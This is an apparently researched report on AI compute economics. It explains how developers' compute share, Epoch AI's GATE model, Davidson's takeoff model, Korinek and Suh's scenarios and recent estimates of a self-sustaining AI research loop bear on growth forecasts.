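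Other outside operators also missed their delivery dates, which left Microsoft's third-quarter capex about $5 billion lower than planned, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by the same amount, Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports. It did not name the operators, but the research firm Aterio used satellite images to look for likely ones. A Texas building that the operator IREN is preparing for Microsoft still had no backup generators or cooling systems on October 21. In New Jersey, about 140 megawatts meant for Microsoft may slip to 2027 because the builder had trouble getting generator permits, then faced more delays when it switched to fuel cells.

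Lower capex can therefore reflect scarce capacity rather than weak demand. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48 percent in the same quarter.

So far these limits have slowed the growth of compute but not stopped it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Sales figures also include chips that still lack a building or a power connection.

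### The leading developers' share of world compute

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the leading developers probably used less than half. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

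| End of 2025 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |
| World, in operation | 12–16 million |
| World, sold | About 20 million |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity. The estimate for chips in operation is a range because a chip may take one quarter or two to go from sale to use. The rest of the world's compute runs recommendation systems for advertising and social media, models from smaller developers, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

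OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while, by taking a larger share of it:

growth of a developer's compute = growth of its share × growth of world compute

In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies together start with 20 percent of world compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year. The last column of the table instead uses 2.5-fold annual growth for the world's compute, which is the recent growth rate of new chip sales. If sales kept growing at that rate, growth in the world's total stock would approach it.

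| Years from start | Share if world compute triples each year | Share if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100%, so impossible |
| 5 | 84% | – |

The developers would be using all of the world's compute after about five and a half years in the first case, and after less than three and a half in the second. Their growth would probably slow earlier, because other users are unlikely to give up all their chips. Once the developers' share stopped rising, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

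Keeping up fourfold growth at that stage would take far more money. If chips keep delivering 49 percent more computing power per dollar each year, annual spending on them has to grow by a factor of about 2.7 (4 / 1.49) each year. Spending of $1 trillion would have to reach about $7 trillion two years later. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop if spending levels off, because even a flat budget keeps adding chips for years and researchers can train new models on the computing power they have.

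OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Developers that take a larger share of the world's compute have to outbid other users, which pushes up prices. By the time of the May estimate, the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30 percent in 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Some deals only move compute from one developer to another, without adding to the world's supply. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, which helped it a great deal.

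### Customers, experiments and final training runs

Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, according to an Epoch AI estimate based on press reports. Serving customers therefore accounted for about 40 percent of the total, compared with no more than 27 percent in the first half of 2026.

Training the finished model uses only a minority of research compute. A developer first runs many smaller experiments to find out which data, designs and training methods work, then uses the best of them in a final training run. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax and found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of each company's research spending.

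Experiments get less computation out of each chip than final runs do, because chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or prepare the next run. If a developer spends $100 million on experiments that use 20 percent of the chips' peak capacity, and $100 million on a final run that uses 40 percent, the experiments perform half as many operations. Experiments' share of spending therefore overstates their share of computation.

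A developer can't always move chips between serving customers and research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI earns part of the revenue but may not control the machines or be able to reassign them to research. Counting this capacity would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's compute.

Where a developer does control the chips, using them for research can cost it a lot of sales. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes an estimate that compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. If these are yearly figures, moving 100 megawatts from customers to research for a year would cost Anthropic up to $5 billion in sales, while its compute bill stayed the same. To be worthwhile, the new model would have to bring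 in at least that much extra profit. Anthropic would lose these sales only if customers were waiting for capacity. If it could already serve everyone without those 100 megawatts, using them for research would cost it no sales.

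## How does Epoch's GATE model represent the loop?

In GATE, the loop runs through the whole world economy. Investment buys computing power, which automates tasks. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. One imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to spend on computing power, and the model leaves out AI sales and loans to developers.

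Epoch AI released GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025, with a website where anyone can change the assumptions and rerun the model. In GATE, the value of compute depends on which tasks AI can do and how much those tasks add to output, whereas the two-equation model of the loop used a number, β, for how strongly revenue responds to compute.

### From investment to effective compute

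The planner can raise effective compute by buying chips, or by paying for research on better chips and better algorithms. Effective compute is

C = Q × S

where Q is the number of operations that all AI chips together can perform in a year, and S is the efficiency of the software, which starts at 1 in 2025.

Chips cost more when the planner buys them quickly. With the default settings in *GATE*, a year's purchases cost

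spending = V × ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

where V is the cost of replacing all existing chips at list price, and x is the new capacity as a fraction of the existing capacity. The 2 is roughly how many years the supply chain needs to expand without large extra costs, based on how long it takes to build a chip factory. The 4 controls how steeply costs rise. It is a judgment, which Epoch AI defends by pointing out that AI chips depend on machines and materials that suppliers can't easily produce in larger quantities.

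By default, the starting stock can perform 10^28 operations a year and each dollar buys 10^18 operations a year, so V is $10 billion.

| New capacity in one year | List price | Cost with adjustment costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the existing stock | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 30% | $3 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 128% | $12.8 billion | $200 billion |

The last row corresponds to the model's starting budget of $200 billion a year. More than 90 percent of that money goes to the extra cost of expanding quickly, which seems far too much. But the starting stock is also very small, equal to about 320,000 H100 chips running nonstop at full speed, while the world had the equivalent of 12 to 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. These two errors partly cancel out. Even after old chips are retired, $200 billion nearly doubles the stock in a year, not far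 from the 2.6-fold growth in the world's actual computing capacity. The formula is much less reliable for budgets many times larger than any company has tried.

Each year 30 percent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete:

change in Q = new capacity − 0.30 × Q

At that rate, half the chips are gone after two years. The 30 percent figure comes from the Titan supercomputer, where graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Titan ran from 2012 to 2019, and replacement chips installed in 2017 lasted longer, so failures alone may not justify such a high rate today.

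Research makes each chip or line of code more productive. For software, the basic equation is

growth of S = θ × (research spending)^λ / S^φ

The exponent λ is 0.14 by default, so doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10 percent. The constant θ makes the equation match recent progress, which Epoch AI puts at 70 percent a year for $5 billion of annual spending. φ controls how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. Growth also slows as S approaches a ceiling of 10,000 times its starting value, and the ceiling alone has halved the growth rate by the time software is 100 times as efficient. Hardware research works the same way, starting from 27.5 percent a year and $100 billion of spending.

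The planner benefits from the two kinds of research at different speeds. A better algorithm runs on every chip already in a data center, but a better chip design helps only when somebody buys the new chip. Putting everything together gives

change in C = (growth of S) × C − 0.30 × C + new capacity × S

If the planner stopped buying chips but kept funding software research, effective compute would still grow at first, by about 40 percent a year (70 minus 30).

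The model also sets a physical limit on computing power, because computers give off heat. The default cap is twenty billion times the starting stock, so it hardly affects the early years.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

The planner divides effective compute between training and running AI. For simplicity, all training compute goes into one run that keeps growing. A larger run lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and more compute for running AI provides more AI workers on each task.

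AI can also do somewhat harder tasks if it uses more compute while working on them. Epoch AI assumes that using 100 times as much of this compute can replace a tenfold larger training run, and that developers can increase it by a factor of 100,000 at most. At that limit, the training run counts as if it were √100,000, or about 316, times larger. This effective size determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do.

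By default, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start and can do all of them when its reach is 10^36.5 effective operations. In between is the "FLOP gap", which measures how much more compute AI needs to get from its first newly automated tasks to full automation. Epoch AI sets the gap at 55 percent of the distance, in powers of ten, between the largest training run at the start (5 × 10^25) and 10^36.5:

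FLOP gap = 0.55 × (36.5 − 25.7) ≈ 5.94

Automation therefore starts to rise when the reach passes 10^30.56 (36.5 − 5.94), and from there

share of tasks automated = 0.10 + 0.90 × (log₁₀(reach) − 30.56) / 5.94

Suppose the largest run has used 10^30 effective operations. Multiplying by 316 gives a reach of 10^32.5, which is 1.94 powers of ten past the starting point, or about 33 percent of the way across the gap. AI can then do 10 percent of tasks plus 33 percent of the other 90 percent, or 39 percent in total.

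Every tenfold increase in the training run adds 15 percentage points:

| Share of tasks automated | Training run needed (effective operations) | Multiple of the starting run |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 10% | 1.1 × 10^28 | 230 |
| 30% | 2.4 × 10^29 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^30 | 100,000 |
| 70% | 10^32 | 2 million |
| 100% | 10^34 | 200 million |

Better software can account for part of each increase. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a 4,800-fold increase requires only 480 times as many actual operations.

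There is little evidence for the numbers behind this table. The 10^36.5 figure comes from Cotra's 2020 report, and Epoch AI treats anything from 10^33 to 10^41 as plausible. Automation starts to rise when the training run reaches six times its starting size if the figure is 10^33, or about 24,000 times if it is 10^41. Epoch AI also says it has only weak evidence for the size of the FLOP gap. In its experience, these two settings and the returns to research affect the results most.

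The function leaves out training data, which may run short. *GATE* also cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. In the table, AI does between 10 and about 50 percent of tasks in that range, so the limit could matter early unless better software greatly reduces the actual operations needed.

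Once AI can do a task, the planner decides how many AI workers to assign to it:

AI workers on a task = compute assigned to the task / compute needed per worker

The easiest task needs 10^15 operations per worker each year and the hardest needs 10^24. If the planner used the whole starting stock on one task, it could run more than 300 million workers on a task halfway along the scale, but only 10,000 on the hardest. Tasks that the AI can barely do need extra compute. If the training run is a tenth of the size a task requires, each worker needs 100 times as much compute. Further training therefore reduces the compute needed for tasks the AI can already do, as well as adding new ones.

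### From automated tasks to output

World output depends on work and on ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

output = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital and A is overall productivity, which stays constant. W combines the work that people and AI do on every task:

W = (average of (work on each task)^−0.65)^(−1/0.65)

Because the exponent is negative, the scarcest tasks limit output most. For example, a hospital that can automate unlimited paperwork still can't treat many more patients without more nurses. Tasks are called complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other. Economists call the resulting bottleneck the Baumol effect.

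How strong is the bottleneck? Suppose AI supplies unlimited work on every task it can do, while the number of people and the amount of ordinary capital stay the same. If displaced workers spread out evenly over the remaining tasks, the equations simplify to

output = (1 − automated share)^−1.65

relative to an economy with no automation. If displaced workers can't switch tasks, the exponent is −1.

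| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers switch | Output if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 3.14 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 7.29 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 44.7 | 10.0 |

When workers can switch tasks, raising automation from 10 to 30 percent increases output by 51 percent. If that takes two years, the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year, even before the planner adds any ordinary capital. Going from 30 to 50 percent automation increases output by another 74 percent, and the gains keep growing because more workers are available for each task AI can't do. With the strongest bottleneck in Epoch AI's range (an exponent of −5 instead of −0.65 in the formula for W), going from 10 to 30 percent still raises output by about 22 percent.

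These figures are upper limits because compute for AI workers is always limited. They still show why a model with bottlenecks can produce very fast growth.

After full automation, the planner can expand work and capital together, so labor no longer slows growth as it ordinarily does. Growth then levels off at a high rate instead of accelerating forever, because productivity is constant.

### From output back to investment

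The planner divides each year's output among five uses:

output = consumption + chips + chip research + software research + ordinary capital

The goal is consumption, and all other spending is meant to increase it later. The planner chooses the yearly amounts that give an average household the most satisfaction over its future, counting later years for less. An extra dollar is also worth less to a richer household. By default, if consumption per person doubles, an extra dollar is worth 37 percent as much as before.

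The planner therefore demands a higher return on investment when people are going to be much richer anyway. The model's settings imply

required return = 5% + 1.45 × yearly growth of consumption per person

If consumption grows by 3 percent a year, an investment has to earn about 9 percent. If it grows by 20 percent, the investment has to earn 34 percent, far more than the 6.5 percent dividend on Meta's preferred shares. The planner invests so heavily in AI because compute earns an enormous return in the model, not because capital is cheap.

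No formula gives the best plan directly, so a computer starts with a guess for each year's spending and keeps adjusting it until further changes no longer improve the plan. The plan covers 160 years, and Epoch AI uses the first 80.

### What the model predicts

Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, who both helped build GATE, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that with the default settings, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. That is about 24 percent of world output and 125 times the $200 billion that Epoch AI takes as the starting budget. World savings are around 27 percent of output, so AI would have absorbed nearly all the money that now goes into houses, factories, roads and other investment.

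Adjustment costs are so steep that even if all of the $25 trillion went to chips, the planner would get only about four times as much new capacity as $200 billion buys. The planner spends the money anyway because, as Potlogea and Ho explain, it can make sense to pay heavily to bring full automation forward. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth a large part of that every year.

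In GATE, economic growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Reaching 30 percent growth, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Both results surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the bottlenecks to hold back growth for longer.

In the default run, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this pace of acceleration "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. They use GATE for general insights and don't offer its numbers as forecasts.

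One reason for the speed is that as soon as AI can do a task in the model, the planner can use it for that task everywhere, provided there is enough compute. In reality, most American businesses weren't using AI in early 2026. GATE also treats physical and mental tasks alike, so AI can do work such as bricklaying without anyone building robots first.

### Three ways to slow the model down

Epoch AI added three optional brakes, which are off by default.

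One allows for research spillovers. A developer that finds a better algorithm rarely captures all the benefit, because competitors copy it, so it invests less in research than would be best for society. To represent this, the planner acts as if only a fraction of its research spending had any effect. Potlogea and Ho set the fraction at one-tenth, which barely changed investment in 2025. The low λ probably explains much of this. Cutting effective research spending by 90 percent reduces the growth of efficiency by only 28 percent (10^−0.14 ≈ 0.72), and the cut doesn't apply to spending on chips.

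Another add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it will eventually automate all of them. Together with research spillovers, this uncertainty reduces AI investment in 2025 from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. But full automation always turns out to be possible in the model, and the planner learns this once AI passes 30 percent of tasks. The add-on therefore shows how uncertainty delays investment, but not what happens if automation stalls. Users can test that separately by capping automation at, say, 80 percent of tasks. Epoch AI reports that if the cap is high enough, the path up to it usually looks similar to the path without a cap.

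The last brake is the assumption that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Its effect grows as automation advances, as the output table shows. The assumption is the most pessimistic one possible, and in reality many people retrain or find other work.

With all three turned on, the world economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the 20th century. Growth passes 30 percent a year around full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that explosive growth is possible in more circumstances than they had thought. They think near-certainty is unjustified either way, and find it hard to see how economists can be confident that such growth won't happen.

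All of these runs still assume instant adoption and an automation function that reaches 100 percent. If either assumption is wrong, it is wrong in every run, so their agreement provides little evidence about the real economy.

### Why companies invest so much less

Actual spending on AI equipment and buildings was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The model's planner would have spent about 25 times as much in 2025. Potlogea and Ho are not sure why the gap is so large. In the model, spillovers and uncertainty explain part of it, but the planner's spending is still many times higher than any real figure.

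They suggest several other reasons. Investors may expect governments to restrict the use of AI or to tax unusually high profits from it. Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work. Investors may also be reluctant to bet on outcomes whose odds they can't estimate, may assume that the future will resemble the past, or may copy one another. Finally, GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

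Potlogea and Ho still regard the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they say this has to be weighed against the harm AI could do. The evidence seems weak, because current investment is the only thing the model can be checked against today, and its prediction is far off. The most likely explanation is that the returns on compute are smaller, or come later, than GATE implies.

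Much of the gap probably comes from the model's use of a planner. The planner counts every benefit to society as a return on compute, but a developer earns only what customers pay. Suppose an AI system saves a hospital $100 and the developer charges $20 for it. The planner would spend up to $100 on the compute, while the developer would lose money if it spent more than $20. Lenders also care about the $20, which will repay them. The planner never has to borrow, so it can move a quarter of world output into AI in a single year, whereas Anthropic had to persuade investors to put up $105 billion.

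GATE doesn't model firms, so it has no price wars, compute commitments or loans that fall due before sales arrive. *GATE* acknowledges that the model doesn't produce wages, prices or interest rates either. The model can therefore help estimate how much compute would be worth building, but it can't show whether AI developers will earn enough to pay for it, which is the harder question for the revenue loop.

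### Research that AI doesn't speed up

GATE can't show whether the revenue loop is stronger than the research loop, because it leaves out AI's direct effect on research. The planner buys research with dollars, and a dollar buys the same amount of research effort however capable AI becomes. Better AI helps research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend on it.

If AI researchers became so cheap that $5 billion paid for ten times as much software research as before, real progress could speed up a great deal. Software would improve no faster in GATE, because the budget would still be $5 billion.

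Spending alone can't make up for this. For software to become 100 times as efficient in one year, it would have to improve more than six times as fast as it does at the start. Because λ is 0.14, research spending would have to rise about 700,000-fold, to some $3,500 trillion, or more than 30 times current world output, even without counting the rising difficulty of research and the ceiling on efficiency. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that a "software intelligence explosion" as people usually describe it, in which AI rapidly improves itself without much more compute or economic growth, isn't possible in GATE. In the model, such an explosion would require the world economy to grow by more than 1,000 percent a year.

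Epoch AI defends the simplification as flexible, because users can choose a higher λ if they expect AI to automate research, or a lower one if they expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck. But λ stays the same for the whole run, so it can't rise as AI improves, and that rise is the central idea of the research loop.

The published settings also differ on how quickly software research gets harder. According to Epoch AI's documentation, progress accelerates if the ratio λ/φ stays above 1, and slows down even with rising investment if it is below 1. The documentation gives a ratio of 1.25 for software, but the defaults in *GATE* are 0.14 for λ and 0.32 for φ, a ratio of only 0.44. The paper seems to calculate φ from a λ of 0.4, then reduce λ to allow for the rising price of research without recalculating φ. Hardware has the same problem, with a ratio of 5.2 in the documentation and 1.8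 in the paper.

AI also can't speed up research in the rest of the economy, such as medicine or materials, because GATE holds overall productivity constant. If anything, this makes GATE's growth figures too low. Epoch AI left this effect out partly because many versions of the model with rising productivity would produce unlimited consumption, which the planner's calculation can't handle.

### Objections from reviewers

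The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model at length, and Epoch AI published his comments. He praised the model for separating hardware from software in a way that, to his knowledge, no earlier economic model had, and he recommended publication in an economics journal. The published paper thanks Golub for his feedback and addresses several of his objections, though not explicitly as a reply to him.

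Golub's main concern is that the relationship between people and AI never changes in the model. An AI system that handles routine work today may make an experienced lawyer more valuable, while a better one may later supervise or replace the lawyer. In GATE, one fixed exponent represents how well any task substitutes for any other throughout the transition. Golub thinks many of the results might not hold if that exponent varied over time or across the economy. *GATE* acknowledges that the real patterns are probably much richer and likely to change, and leaves them for later work. His concern seems justified, since all the gains in the output table depend on that exponent.

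Golub also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, to see how they would change the timing of automation. He considered this an easy addition that economists would expect. The paper responds that users can already simulate some policies, such as a tax on chips or a limit on training runs, but it leaves modeling actual markets for later.

The add-on for research spillovers can only reduce investment, and Golub questions whether the adjustment should go in that direction. AI could contribute to biological threats or political instability, and developers don't pay for that harm, so they may already do more research than is good for society. They may also overinvest to win a market in which one company takes most of the profit. Real investment could therefore be too high, even though GATE's planner would spend far more than companies do.

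He also found the trade-off between training and running AI unclear, because the largest models usually cost the most per token. In GATE, a larger training run never makes a task more expensive. According to the paper, a smaller model may sometimes be cheaper for simple tasks, but this should have only a modest effect on the results.

Golub's other disagreement is partly about wording. *GATE* describes AI as turning labor into something an economy can accumulate, like machines. He points out that a copy of Claude working on a problem exists only while it is running, and that chips and algorithms are what accumulate. Epoch AI calls the description a metaphor and says that other ways of setting up the model would give similar predictions.

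Other critics disagree about whether GATE predicts too much growth or too little. Skeptics told Epoch AI that the model leaves out slow adoption, robotics and the market power of large companies, all of which would reduce growth. Some AI researchers called it far too conservative because it doesn't let AI take over research. Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both sides as a reason to take the results seriously. But the two groups object to different parts of the model, so their objections don't necessarily cancel out. Adding both slow adoption and automated research could produce a long delay followed by much faster growth than GATE shows.

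## What weight do other models give to investment and to automated research?

Most models in which AI can take over research treat investment more simply than GATE does. They either assume a rule for how spending grows or hold computing power fixed, so they are more useful for understanding the research loop than the revenue loop.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's mental tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He calls this period the takeoff. His best guess is that the effective compute in the largest training run has to grow 10,000-fold over this period, though he considers anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

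The model doesn't simulate decisions about how much to invest. Instead, spending after the "wake up" point grows at rates that Davidson chose after looking at chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. AI's economic success affects the budget only through the growth rate of the world economy. If that rate rises from 3 to 7 percent a year, growth in spending on the largest training run also rises by four percentage points.

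AI enters research much as it enters the rest of the economy. If AI does half of all research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work on each task. AI can also do far more work on its own half than people did. With Davidson's settings, the gain from automating a share x of the tasks lies between

1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

so automating half of them speeds up research between twofold and eightfold. Some inputs can't be automated at all, such as the compute that software researchers need for experiments, and these limit the gain further.

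Davidson also ran the model without AI automation, and the takeoff lasted about 12 years instead of about five. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automated research, because in the 12-year run AI also doesn't raise world output and therefore doesn't increase the money available for training.

His median results from 10,000 runs with varied settings help to separate the two effects. Converted from doubling times to continuously compounded yearly rates, they are:

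| Years before full automation | Growth of world output | Growth of operations per dollar | Growth of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 22% | 24% |
| 5 | 8% | 26% | 29% |
| 2 | 29% | 58% | 58% |
| 1 | 99% | 231% | 347% |

All three rates add to the growth of effective compute in the largest training run. Between ten years and two years before full automation, output growth rises by 26 percentage points, and the combined growth of chips and software rises by 69 points. Research therefore contributes nearly three-quarters of the acceleration from these sources. The split is rough because each median can come from a different run of the model, and part of the faster research comes from bigger human research budgets. Davidson also considers the output figures too high, because AI in the model starts work as soon as it is ready.

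Growth in spending isn't among the seven parameters he ranks as most important for the length of the takeoff. The top parameters are the compute needed to train AI that can do every mental task and the size of the 10,000-fold gap, followed by how much a doubling of research effort speeds up progress and the returns to software research. The median date of full automation is 2043 when the median training requirement is about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering that requirement by a factor of 100,000 brings the date forward to about 2034.

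Spending still matters, as a simpler version of his calculation without AI automation shows. Developers cover one of the four powers of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest run. They cover the other three at about 0.4 a year, so the takeoff lasts about eight years. Doubling worldwide spending every three years supplies about 0.1 of that 0.4. If worldwide spending and the largest run's share of chips both stayed flat, while research continued as before, the takeoff would last

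4 / (0.4 − 0.1) ≈ 13 years

Davidson also gives automated research more weight than investment when he compares his forecast with Cotra's earlier one. He attributes about six years of the difference between their dates to early AI systems that speed up research and raise output, and about two years to faster growth in the share of world output spent on training.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies what happens to output and wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do every task that people can do. In the paper's main model, investment can't make AGI arrive sooner, because the complexity of the hardest task that AI can do grows at a fixed rate, much as chip performance has. Investment only determines how many machines are available to do the tasks.

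That still makes a large difference. In the model, a unit of capital does as much work on an automated task as one worker, and every task is needed to produce the final output. Let K be the amount of capital and L the number of workers. The equations imply that labor remains scarce only while

share of tasks automated < K / (K + L)

With three units of capital per worker, the limit is 75 percent of tasks. Beyond it, there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they could do, so people work on some of those tasks too and earn only what a machine would. Output stays proportional to K + L, and further automation doesn't raise it until the economy builds more machines. If investment raises capital to nine units per worker, the limit rises to 90 percent. Labor would then be scarce again in an economy that had automated 80 percent of its tasks.

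Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | There are always harder tasks left | Output and wages grow about as they did over the past century |
| Baseline AGI | AI can do every task within 20 years | Much faster growth, but wages collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | AI can do every task within five years | About ten times the usual growth, but wages collapse |
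| Burst of automation | AI soon does many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes these scenarios and identifies the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between them.

Korinek and Suh come closest to stopping investment in two extreme cases, one where capital never grows and one where it adjusts immediately whenever AI learns to do new tasks. They prove that, for a wide class of preferences, the effects of automation on output and wages lie between the two, however much households save. Stopping investment in their model therefore reduces the gains from AI but doesn't delay AI, the reverse of what happens in the revenue loop.

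In Korinek and Suh's main model, AI doesn't automate research. An extension adds this automation, which raises the returns to both capital and labor and can make output take off if it goes far enough. Another extension treats compute as a special kind of capital. Compute may earn very high returns while it is scarce, but it earns the same as other capital once the economy has enough. On this account, the high prices that developers paid for short-term compute in 2026 are a poor guide to what data centers will earn later.

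### The AI Futures Project's timeline model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will be able to do all coding and when it will become superintelligent. The model takes growth in compute as an input rather than calculating it from AI sales. In 2026, the Project estimated how revenue rises with capability, but calculating compute growth from sales would also require an estimate of how much new compute that revenue funds.

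The research loop is much more detailed. AI first takes over more of the coding that research requires. Later it also improves in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both changes make better use of the available compute and lead to better AI, which then does more of the research.

The date of fully automated coding depends heavily on how AI's time horizon grows. This is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI can complete with a given reliability. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings of its time horizon and the next one takes five months:

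| Time for each further doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|
| 10 percent shorter than the last | 33 months |
| Always five months | 50 months |
| 10 percent longer than the last | 80 months |

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, reports that the Project's parameter for this effect could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The Project's model has 33 parameters. In that model, the time from automated coding to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. With one forecaster's settings, the model gives a 38 percent chance that better taste alone would make progress faster and faster, and a median of five years from automated coding to superintelligence.

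A revision to the model shows how much the forecast depends on the research loop. The December 2025 version puts fully automated coding about three to five years later than the Project's earlier models, in large part because the forecasters now expect AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding.

METR's own version has only eight parameters and deliberately cautious assumptions. It leaves out fully automated coding and superhuman research taste, which drive the Project's faster scenarios. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032. In most runs, AI research produces 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035. The research loop can therefore have very large effects even in a cautious model, but the forecast depends on compute growing at its recent pace, and the model leaves out who pays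 for that growth.

### Is the research loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, don't forecast a date. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or more compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their test multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of better algorithms > 1

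The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of everything that goes into research. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling each year for both, so

return to research = ln(3) / ln(3) = 1

They get the last number from the historical relationship between training compute and the index. The slope is about 6.5, so doubling effective compute adds 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2) and a tenfold increase adds 15. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute would.

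The missing number is how much one extra point increases research effort. The loop sustains itself if this is at least

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 percent more research effort per point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, this gives

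ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, a little over half of what it needs.

Suppose a better algorithm doubles efficiency and adds 4.5 points. Further improvements are then harder to find, and research effort would have to double to maintain the rate of progress. With a strength of 0.56, the more capable AI raises effort by only 48 percent (2^0.56 ≈ 1.48), so progress slows unless the developer hires more researchers or buys more chips.

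Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 0.56 |
| AI only doubled productivity | 0.28 |
| Productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first ten points and reached fourfold over the last six (strength over the last six) | 1.06 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it is based on employees' own reports. The gain also measures only engineers' work, which is one part of research. On the other hand, they think each new point is probably worth more than the last, and an average over 16 points hides any recent rise in that value.

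The tenfold figure comes from one of the estimates they cite for progress in the whole process of building a model. But research inputs may be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are growing much faster as a result, the return to research is lower than the last row implies.

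Past growth rates may also be a poor guide to automated research. Epoch AI argues that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay an acceleration. For example, a million AI researchers can't help much if everyone has to wait for the same training run to finish. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

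### Adding revenue to the calculation

The calculation holds compute fixed, so it leaves out the revenue loop. Cunningham and colleagues include that loop in their theory but don't estimate its strength, partly because they expect the broader economic effects to be slower. Leaving aside spending on data, their full condition is

research loop + training compute loop + research compute loop > 1

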